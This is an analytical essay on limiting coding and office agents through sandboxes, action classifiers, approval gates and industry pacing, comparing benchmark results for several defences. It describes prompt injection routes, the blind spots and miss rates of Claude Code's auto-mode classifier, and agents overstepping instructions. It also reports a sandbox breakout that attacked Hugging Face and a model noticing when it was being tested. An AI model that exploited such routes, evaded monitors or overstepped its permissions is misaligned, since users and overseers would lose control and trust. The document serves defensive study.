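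In *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, the economist paulgp also treats the problem as one of probabilities that people can change, and focuses on using containers to change them. He argues that whether bypass mode is acceptable depends entirely on the environment, not on how far the user trusts the model. That goes too far, because the chance that an agent will do damage also matters, and the Trajectory Labs tests suggest that it varies widely between models. But the environment is usually easier to improve, because a developer can list the passwords and files on a machine in an afternoon, whereas estimating how often an agent will do something disastrous is much harder.

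The formula leaves out the time it takes to set up the boundary. *Agentics*, a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, argues that people want agents that are autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but in practice can have only two of the three. It estimates that building an isolated service for background agents takes a month. If the finished service needs no prompts and the chance of damage is 1%, it saves 9.5 minutes per task compared with bypass mode. It would then take about 1,000 tasks to make up for a month of 160 working hours. Stripe runs enough tasks to get there in less than a week, but a developer who gives an agent five tasks a day would need about 200 working days. Such a developer would do better to use a built-in sandbox or rent a hosted one.

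The formula also understates the gain from running agents in parallel. In the example, a person spends 25 minutes per task answering prompts, so they could handle at most 19 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents were running. With the sandbox, prompts take 4 minutes per task and the maximum rises to 120. Nobody could review 120 substantial changes in a day, so review would become the limit. Stripe's engineers no longer approve each step, but they still review every pull request.

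Irreversible harm, such as a leak of customers' medical records, has no recovery time to put into the formula. For such harm, a team needs to judge the boundary by whether it makes the harm impossible or at least much less likely, rather than by the average minutes saved per task.

### Costs that the builders admit

Anthropic first ran Cowork's whole agent inside the virtual machine. This was a strong design because no program outside had the authority to let the agent out. But if the virtual machine failed to start, users could not use Cowork at all, even to ask the agent what had gone wrong. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. It says this made little difference to security because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. It also moved some locally installed tools outside, partly because updates to the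 virtual machine kept breaking them.

Isolation can hide an agent's activity from security staff. Many companies install software on staff computers to watch for signs of an attack, but that software detects Cowork's virtual machine only as a single program and can't inspect its contents. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company whose rules require live monitoring might therefore have to delay or forbid Cowork because of the boundary.

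The list of approved destinations can also permit more than intended. An outside party reported to Anthropic that data could leave Cowork through a destination the product needed to work. The sandbox had worked as configured. Anthropic has since narrowed what Cowork can do there, and now treats each entry on such a list as permission to use everything the destination offers. It found that well-tested components, such as gVisor and the software that runs virtual machines, had held up, while the proxy it wrote itself had failed. Boundaries at AI laboratories also failed in 2026, with more serious results. A team that builds its own boundary should therefore expect set-up to take longer, because the boundary needs testing.

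### Whether people take more risks once they feel safe

A boundary might encourage people to give agents more access, which would undo some of its benefit. The best-known argument of this kind is in the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which concluded that the safety equipment American law required in new cars had not reduced road deaths overall. Peltzman argued that people drove less carefully because they felt better protected, so fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did. Other economists have disputed the size of this effect, known as risk compensation, but it could plausibly apply to agents.

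A developer who trusts a sandbox might give the agent more folders and passwords and approve more destinations. In the example above, each of these steps could raise the recovery time from 10 minutes towards 960, while the 8 remaining prompts would still take 4 minutes. If the chance of damage is 1%, the sandbox no longer saves time over bypass mode once recovery takes 560 minutes.

Anthropic's experience is consistent with this worry, since it now routinely gives Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier. But the company attributes the change to failures becoming less likely and to how much more it would now lose by going without more capable agents. Its developers are also more productive with the extra access, so the access may well be worth the risk. Anthropic has not accepted every risk, and in April 2026 it decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview because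 the damage the model could do was too great.

People can also become bolder without a sandbox. In January 2026 Willison predicted that "we're due a Challenger disaster" with coding agents, referring to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after NASA had grown used to flying with a known fault. Someone who runs an agent in bypass mode for six months without an accident may start giving it more access. A fair test of risk compensation would compare how quickly users expand an agent's access with a boundary and without one.

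Unlike a seat belt, which doesn't stop its wearer from speeding, a sandbox still limits what an agent can reach when its user becomes careless. Somebody has to change the boundary to expose more files or services, and a company can control who does that. Anthropic lets organisations require Claude Code's built-in sandbox and prevent developers from loosening it. It offers no such control for development containers, because Claude Code will also run outside them, so a company that relies on containers has to enforce their use in some other way.

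Giving an agent more access can be reasonable if that access has its own cap. While investigating why an application on Fly's servers was slow to start, Willison realised he could work much faster if Claude Code could deploy test versions itself. He created a separate Fly organisation with a $5 budget and gave the agent a key that worked only there. The agent could then spend money and change live servers, but it could waste no more than $5.

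A team that gives a sandboxed agent the password to its production database has no such cap. The agent could delete customer records over an approved connection, and resetting the sandbox would not restore them.

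## The view that consequential actions should wait for a check

For some useful jobs, an agent has access to a production database, a bank account or a customer's inbox. Supporters of a third view think an agent should wait for a check before taking an action that could do lasting harm, even if this slows the work. Some of them apply the same reasoning to AI companies, and want a company to show that it can control a new model before developing it further.

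### Why average time saved can mislead

If a check holds up a harmless deletion until tomorrow, the team loses a day. If nobody checks and the deletion was a mistake, the team may lose the data for good. Suppose a check takes a small company 30 hours a year, and that without it there is a 1% chance each year of a loss equal to 2,000 hours of work:

- With the check, the company loses 30 hours every year.
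- Without it, the company loses an average of 20 hours a year: nothing in most years, but 2,000 hours in one year out of a hundred.

Dropping the check saves an average of 10 hours a year. But if a loss of 2,000 hours would put the company out of business, dropping the check also gives it about a 10% chance of closing within ten years. The average doesn't reflect this risk because it includes closure only as a loss of 2,000 hours.

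The average loss is also hard to estimate. If the true chance of the loss were 2% a year instead of 1%, the average loss would be 40 hours and the check would save time. The company could not easily tell which figure was right, because the chance of going five years without the loss would be 95% at the lower figure and 90% at the higher one.

OpenAI considers whether a harm can be reversed when it decides which dangers from its models to prepare for. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for this decision, one of which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

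Waiting can also do lasting harm. An agent that notices a break-in at 3 a.m. may need to disconnect a server before anyone wakes up. The argument therefore supports checks on actions where a mistake would do far more harm than a delay, and these are far fewer than all the actions an agent takes.

### A second model that checks risky actions

The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks only some of the agent's actions. The agent can read files and search text without a check because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review and reverse those edits with version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to the classifier unless the user has specifically allowed it. Turning on auto mode suspends broad permissions the user granted earlier, such as a rule that allows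 every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also received the removed material did worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. One that received only the proposed actions missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

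In the fast first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning. If an action doesn't pass, the model reasons step by step about the same material in a second stage. Most actions pass the first stage, so the longer delay affects only a few.

The classifier checks each action against more than twenty rules on what to block, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user has authorised. Anything the agent decided for itself counts as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared group of computers, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job could belong to someone else.

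After a block, the harness tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user for instructions. If the agent is running with no user interface, Claude Code ends the run, so the check can still cause an overnight job to fail.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history on the server. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

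### Separate roles and single-use approvals

One way to avoid guessing about consent is to make each approval name the exact action. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, builds a system that does this. It borrows an old rule from accounting, under which nobody may both propose a sensitive transaction and approve it. The system has four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
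- The policy gate answers allow, ask or deny. "Ask" refers the action to a person, and if that person does not reply in time, the system treats the silence as a refusal.
- The executor checks the approval again and then runs the action.
- The auditor regularly reads the log of decisions and actions, and reports anything unresolved.

The planner can submit an action as a structured record, with an operation from a fixed list and the full path of each file. The gate then does not have to interpret a shell command.

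Each approval allows one exact action to run once. When the gate approves a script, it records a digest, a short code computed from the script's contents. The executor computes the digest again before running the script and refuses if the two differ. If a person approves a script that deletes two old branches and the agent then adds a third, the digest changes and the executor won't run the script. The agent also cannot reuse the approval the next day.

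Jing added both protections after tests showed that the system needed them. An early version approved the description of an action without checking the script itself. In two of seven tests, a script altered after approval deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven scripts ran. A later version still let some approvals be reused, until Jing made each one single-use.

The gate's routine look-ups take a few milliseconds at most, so nearly all the waiting comes from actions that the gate refers to a person. Keeping a reliable log was harder, because the log lost 31% of its records when eight processes wrote to it at once. Jing fixed this by having the processes take turns, which made each write about 4.5 times slower.

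The separation fails if one agent can approve another's request, because the agents are then in effect approving their own work. It also needs other limits, since roles and approvals alone still let many attacks through. Adding an operating-system sandbox cut the success rate of Jing's own test attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. Jing is the paper's only author, and nobody else appears to have repeated the tests.

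### Human approval for production systems

A simpler design lets the agent work freely on copies and test systems but requires a person to approve anything that affects customers or money. Eric Capuano, who directs security operations at Black Hills Information Security, recommends this in comments published by Global Security Mag. He wants human approval for any action that "writes, deletes, moves money, or touches production" until the agent's record justifies removing that step.

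Read literally, "writes" would cover every file edit and bring back the constant prompts that developers dislike. Limiting the rule to production makes it much less burdensome. If an agent takes 200 actions to fix a bug and only the final release affects production, a person has to respond only once. That person can also give the one important request more time than they could give each of 200 trivial ones.

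Building the record that Capuano asks for takes a long time. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 production changes still has about a 5% chance of making 3,000 in a row without a failure. To rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence, a team would therefore need about 3,000 clean changes. At ten changes a week, this would take nearly six years, and the team would have to start again whenever it switched to a new model. Most teams that remove the approval step will rely on much weaker evidence.

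Ryan McCurdy of Liquibase, which sells software for managing database changes, says in the same collection that companies cannot have a person review every decision, because this "defeats much of the reason companies are adopting agents". He prefers fixed policies that an action must satisfy before it reaches a critical system. McCurdy's company benefits from that advice, but his point is sound for frequent, predictable actions. For example, a rule can safely allow refunds of up to $20. Rules are less useful for an unusual database change, where the danger depends on details that no rule covers.

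### Agreement and disagreement with the case for boundaries

People who favour checks mostly want firm boundaries as well. Before he mentions approval, Capuano recommends narrow permissions and a network that blocks every destination by default. Auto mode lets an agent edit project files freely, and Cursor lets one work freely in a sandbox, because the user can easily undo the damage. People who favour checks and people who favour boundaries also both want something other than the agent to enforce the limits. When Jing told three models to seek approval before any dangerous action, one took the words "please execute this" as permission.

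Supporters of checks and supporters of boundaries disagree about what to do when a job requires dangerous access. An agent that pays invoices must be able to send money. A boundary can restrict it to one account and cap the total, but the agent could still pay a false invoice within those limits. Supporters of checks would make at least the larger payments wait for approval, whereas supporters of boundaries would lower the cap until they could tolerate the loss. A low cap works for small, frequent payments, but a company that has to pay a $2 million invoice must set the cap at least that high.

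They also disagree about how much to trust the boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors what its models do in most settings and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company admits that these new requirements slow releases. A team that uses a released model for ordinary coding faces a smaller risk, so a sandbox may be enough for much of its work.

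### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They think semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. How much better depends on the task, the degree of autonomy and the kind of human involvement.

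This definition rules out less than the title suggests. Stripe's coding agents would probably count as semi-autonomous, because each is confined to its own machine and people review its work. An agent in bypass mode on a laptop full of administrator passwords would be much closer to what the paper opposes.

One objection is that risk depends on more than autonomy. An agent with complete freedom inside an empty container can do less harm than one that asks a person's permission for every bank transfer and always gets it. The paper's claim is more convincing when the agent's access stays the same, because removing a check can hardly make that agent safer.

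Another objection is that a ban on development targets the wrong stage. Donald McFarlane, a board member at the security company Xcape, argues in Global Security Mag's collection that safeguards should focus on how people use AI systems, not on who may build them. He was responding to Amodei's proposals, but his point also applies here, because the same model can be semi-autonomous or fully autonomous depending on the harness and the settings a user chooses. Vendors still decide which settings to offer, though. Anthropic, for example, could remove bypass mode from Claude Code.

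McCurdy's complaint about having a person check every decision applies less to the paper, which calls only for people to keep some control. A company could meet that standard with a sandbox and one approval before each release.

OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company says nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

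### Pacing the whole industry

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 call for slower progress, Amodei gave two reasons why safety work needed time to keep up. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could behave in ways nobody wanted. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. This is the argument from irreversible loss on a much larger scale, and it depends on a forecast that others can reasonably dispute.

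Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to halt development. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
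3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for a law, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the delay.

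OpenAI proposed a different kind of check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The proposal is based on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Safety-critical industries have relied on safety cases for decades, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on their use for advanced AI. OpenAI admits it cannot yet make the documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

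OpenAI's guidelines cover how to train models to behave as intended, how to contain them and how to monitor them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposed safeguard that would automatically pause a training run and alert a staff member when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. The guidelines do not cover the use of finished models, so they would not affect a company whose coding agent has access to its database. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the measures would be enough but thinks they would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

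Having to make a safety case delays a company little if it can quickly show that its model is safe, but might delay one with a serious problem for years. A 60-day waiting period delays both by the same amount. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, points out that a checkpoint is only as reliable as its tests. It reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. A fixed wait doesn't depend on a test result, but it helps only if people use the time to look for problems.

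In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors estimating the risk and governments enforcing the limit. Its example is a ceiling of 1% per month on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A company that stayed at that ceiling for a year could create a total risk of about 11%. The group concedes that such a system would need more preparation and might be difficult to run well.

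### Replies to the pacing proposals

Some critics think ordinary security measures make a slowdown unnecessary. Capuano attributes the Hugging Face attack to an agent that had too much access and whose logs nobody was watching in real time. He says companies already know how to prevent such failures and need not wait for governments. Ted Miracco, chief executive of the security company Approov, wants AI companies held legally and financially responsible for misuse of their products. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for the largest losses because no company could pay for damage worth many times its value.

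Others think a slowdown would be desirable but unworkable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials fear losing their lead to China. 80,000 Hours adds that a company pausing alone will fall further behind as AI takes over more research. A one-month pause today puts a company about a month behind, but a rival whose AI could do all its research might make several months' progress in that time.

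OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

Common rules would need government support, and the first responses were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a limit on the pace of development.

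Some politicians want to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

Critics also question the motives behind the plan. McFarlane warns that companies already spending billions could afford to comply with safety rules, while smaller competitors might not be able to. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

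Karpf's objection follows the same principle as Jing's design, that whoever proposes an action should not also approve it. Under Amodei's first step, evaluators could inspect a company and report on it, but the company would still decide whether to continue. His later proposal would instead let the authorities block a model they considered too dangerous.

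## How much useful work access limits block

The three views disagree partly about how much legitimate work a limit stops. Researchers can measure this by counting the harmless actions that the limit blocks or the tasks that an agent fails to finish because of it. The two counts can differ widely, because an agent can often work around a blocked action but may fail the task if that action is the one that saves the result.

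### Anthropic's test of its classifier

For refused actions in everyday coding, the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which tested auto mode's action classifier on three sets of data:

- 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work with Claude Code.
- 52 real actions in which Claude overreached. An employee had refused the action at the time, or someone flagged it afterwards.
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, such as sending passwords inside a web address. Many of them disguised what they were doing.

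| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flags, so it can clear harmless actions flagged by mistake but can't catch a dangerous one that the first stage let through.

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is based on far more data, but that data comes from Anthropic's own staff. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in, though users can add their company's code host, storage and internal services. A company that skips this step may see more false denials than Anthropic did, because the classifier won't trust the company's ordinary servers.

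### Forty false blocks for each dangerous action

Because dangerous actions are rare, even a false denial rate of 0.4% can produce far more false blocks than correct ones. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, a figure chosen only for illustration, the classifier would block about 40 of the 9,999 harmless calls. It would have an 83% chance of catching the dangerous one, so on average it would make about 48 false blocks for each dangerous action it stopped. The first stage alone would block about 850 of the harmless calls.

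If dangerous actions were ten times as common, the ratio would fall to about five to one, even though the classifier would be no more accurate. A high proportion of false blocks therefore does not by itself mean that the classifier is bad.

The effect of 40 false blocks in 10,000 calls depends on what happens after each one. In auto mode, the agent can usually try another route. If each retry took 30 seconds, the false blocks would add 20 minutes in total. If the agent had to wait five minutes for a person each time, they would add more than three hours. If every block ended the session, an agent that made 200 checked calls would have about a 55% chance of losing its work to a false block.

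The retry also explains why the second stage is worth its extra misses. Claude Code allows 20 denials per session. False denials would reach that limit after about 235 checked calls with the first stage alone, which a long job could easily make, but only after about 5,000 with both stages.

Retrying helps only if the agent has another way to do the task. An agent that must upload its results to an unfamiliar server will keep failing until the user approves the server. Anthropic reports how many actions auto mode blocked in its test, but not how many tasks failed as a result.

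### Jing's benchmark

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Jing measured completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. Jing tested the separation of planner, gate, executor and auditor on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse approvals, and 32 tests of whether the system fails safely when part of it is broken.

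Jing compared eight versions of the system, from no checks to the full design inside a sandbox. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that were capable of running.

| Version | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 98.3% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 100% | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 100% | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 88.9% | 7.7% |

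The sandbox accounts for the final reduction in attacks and for all of the lost work. It blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%, though with so few tasks the true rate could be from 5% to 22%.

Jing traces those six denials to a mismatch between two settings. The gate let the agent write to its workspace and to the computer's temporary folder, while the sandbox let it write only to the session's working directory. An agent could get approval to save a file in the temporary folder and then be blocked by the sandbox. Making the two lists match would probably recover some of these tasks, and would at least let the agent know about the block before it started.

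Written instructions appeared to block fewer ordinary tasks, but Jing counted a request for confirmation as if the action had gone ahead. Claude Opus 5, told to seek approval before anything dangerous, failed to carry out only one of 30 ordinary tasks, though it also let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks. It asked for confirmation in 28% of its runs on ordinary tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 63%. In an unattended job, each request would have left the agent waiting for an answer.

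### How AgentDojo measures finished work

Most other figures on lost work come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to test prompt injection. It simulates an office worker's email and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. An agent gets one of 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. Code then checks the agent's answer and what changed in the simulated accounts, so no model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

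For the security tests, the benchmark adds an injected instruction, for example in an email. Pairing each task with each of the attacker's goals in the same setting gives 629 cases. Researchers then report three figures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of the 97 tasks the agent finishes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of the 629 cases in which it finishes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.
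- **Attack success rate** is the share in which the attacker's goal comes about.

A limit can lower an agent's benign utility, which is its success rate when there is no attack, and raise its success rate under attack, because an agent that ignores the attacker is more likely to finish the user's task. Benign utility is the better measure of lost work, since most tasks involve no attack.

The share of tasks an agent finishes under access limits means little unless we know the share it finishes without them. In 2024, even the best models finished fewer than 66% of the tasks when nobody was attacking them. If a protected agent finishes 60%, the limits may therefore have blocked almost none of its work or a third of it, depending on how much the same model finishes without limits.

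### Crude filters

Some of the simplest defences block the most useful work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the results of AgentDojo's built-in defences on 76 tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent finished 67.1% of the tasks with no defence and 42.1% with a classifier that looks for injected instructions in whatever the agent reads. The classifier cut attack success to 7.9%, but it aborts the run when it flags a possible injection, so a false alarm leaves the task unfinished. Auto mode avoids this kind of loss by letting the agent try again.

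A stronger model does not remove the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a detector called PIGuard cut the share of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro finished from 89.5% to 54.4%. Without the detector, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, so users would have lost more than a third of their finished tasks to block attacks that mostly failed anyway.

A better detector can recover most of the blocked work. *CT0* (2026) compares two guards, System 1 and System 2, on 32 AgentDojo tasks. The agent finished 23 tasks without a guard, 13 with System 1 and 22 with System 2. System 2 also let through only 2 of 64 attacks, compared with 4 for System 1.

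Even the same defence can block very different amounts of useful work. AgentDojo's tool filter asks a model to choose the tools a task will need before the agent starts, and removes the rest. In the GPT-4o results above, the filter did not reduce task completion, which was 69.7%. In *NOMOS* (2026), it cut completion from 79.2% to 58.3%. The filter does harm when the agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs a tool that was removed. Whether this happens depends on both the task and the model choosing the tools.

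### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, a 2025 design, goes much further than a filter. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads emails, files and web pages but can't choose any actions. An interpreter runs the program and checks where each piece of data came from before letting it reach a sensitive tool. An email that tells the agent to send money to a stranger can't change the program.

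The first model must therefore plan without seeing the data. If a user asks it to pay the bill in a file, it has to write code that extracts the amount and the account number before it knows what the bill looks like. When three other teams ran CaMeL, it finished between 30% and 38% of tasks. *AttriGuard* (2026) attributes CaMeL's low score to this "blind decision-making".

Those teams ran CaMeL as a comparison for their own designs, and some of the loss may come from the way they set it up. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that CaMeL needs a description of the format of each tool's results. An ordinary agent does not need one because it sees each result before deciding what to do next. These descriptions only have to be written once, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* does not count the need for them as a limit of the design.

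The data checks also reduce how much work agents finish. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with those checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but finished far fewer tasks. With the checks off, nearly all of one group of attacks got through on one model. The paper's own design, RANDORI, came close to perfect security while finishing as many tasks as an unprotected agent, which suggests that security of this kind need not block so much work.

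*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts a policy check between the agent and its tools. A model writes a short list of permitted actions from the user's request and updates it as the agent learns more. A mathematical solver compares each new list with the old one. If the update only removes permissions, it takes effect automatically, but if it adds any, somebody has to approve it.

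Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email says. At first the agent can only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read and post Slack messages, and the user approves. If one of those messages contains a hidden order to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need the user's approval again before it could send email.

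With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent finished about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of updates to the agent's permission list added permissions, and the researchers automatically approved all of these to imitate a careless user. When they kept the initial list fixed, the agent finished fewer tasks because it could not get permissions it needed later.

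### Designs from 2026

The most informative result of 2026 comes from KAIROS (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which runs an unmodified agent in a virtual machine and checks everything the agent tries to change or send outside it. Like most monitors, KAIROS can allow or refuse an action, but it can also hold the action while the agent carries on.

Suppose an agent is following a set-up guide that includes installing a git hook. Many legitimate guides include this step, but an attacker could use it to plant harmful code. A monitor that has to decide immediately will either block legitimate guides or let the attack through. KAIROS instead writes the hook to a temporary copy of the project that only the agent can see. If the hook later tries to send out a private key, KAIROS blocks the transmission and discards the hook. If the hook only tidies the code, KAIROS can add it to the real project.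 When the fixed policy does not settle the question, a second model or a person decides.

Agents finished 85.1% of AgentDojo tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it, while attack success fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. A strict version that refused every action the policy did not clearly allow finished only 42.7% of tasks and was no better at stopping attacks. Holding doubtful actions instead of refusing them recovered all of the lost work.

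AttriGuard instead runs the model again whenever the agent proposes an action, using a version of what the agent has read in which phrases that sound like orders are rewritten as neutral statements. If the agent no longer proposes the action, AttriGuard blocks it, because something in the material presumably ordered it. With most models, this hardly affected how many tasks the agent completed. But Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, finished about 20% fewer travel tasks, because over long tasks it often behaved differently on the second run even when nobody had attacked it.

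The table compares these results with tests of three other designs from 2026. *SecureClaw* (2026) tests a design that keeps the ordinary loop, as Progent does. NOMOS turns a written policy into a policy gate. *ToolFence* (2026) compares actions with a plan and sends only the unexpected ones to a model for review. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports more measurements of CaMeL and Progent. Percentages in brackets are for the same agent without limits.

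| Design | Tested by | Model and test set | Tasks finished without attack | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *AttriGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92 AgentDojo tasks | 38.0% | – |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 29.9% | – |
| CaMeL | *Agent-Sentry* | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 31.0% | 26.6 seconds per run |
| CaMeL | *ToolFence* | Qwen3-Max, 200 AgentDojo cases | – | 81.7 seconds per case (6.3 with no limit) |
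| Progent | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | About the same as with no limit | Approval for 6% of policy updates |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 60.8% | – |
| Progent | *Agent-Sentry* | Two test sets | 93.7% and 69.2% | 4.3 seconds per run on the first set |
| SecureClaw | *SecureClaw* | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 60.8% | – |
| AttriGuard | *AttriGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92 AgentDojo tasks | 67.4% | A second model run for each step that uses a tool |
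| NOMOS | *NOMOS* | 16 AgentDojo tasks, three runs each | 70.8% (79.2%) | – |
| ToolFence | *ToolFence* | Qwen3-Max, 200 AgentDojo cases | – | 10.3 seconds per case (6.3 with no limit) |
| KAIROS | Hempel and colleagues | Three models, AgentDojo | 85.1% (82.7%) | About 2 milliseconds per operation, plus any review of held actions |

The rows come from different models and selections of tasks, so KAIROS's 85.1% does not show that it is better than AttriGuard, at 67.4%. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In SecureClaw's test, CaMeL finished 29 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks, while Progent finished 59 tasks and let 24 attacks through. A bank might accept CaMeL's lower task completion for a payments agent, but a team using an agent to sort its own calendar probably would not.

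CaMeL is also the slowest design in the table, because it calls models repeatedly to write and correct its programs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on a typical task it used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for) as an unprotected GPT-4o agent. A policy gate built from fixed rules avoids most of this overhead. ToolFence calls a model only for actions outside its plan and adds four seconds per case, compared with 75 for CaMeL.

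### Agents that do not know what stopped them

AgentDojo's agents handle email and payments. Coding agents in a sandbox have a further problem, because even basic test and build commands often need unexpected access. If a test fails because the sandbox has blocked the network, an agent that sees only a failed connection may reasonably conclude that the server is down and try again.

Such confusion may explain why Cursor's sandboxed agents kept retrying refused commands until Cursor named the restriction in the error messages. According to Haugland, describing the restrictions in the command tool's instructions had not been enough. Haugland doesn't give benchmark scores from before and after the new messages, so it is unclear how much of the original loss remained.

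### How much of the loss comes from the limit itself

When a limit blocks useful work, the cause may be the limit itself or a poor fit between the limit and the agent. A ban on network access will stop any agent from downloading a package. But a vague error message, two conflicting lists of folders, or a detector that ends the run after one false alarm can lose work that the limit didn't have to block.

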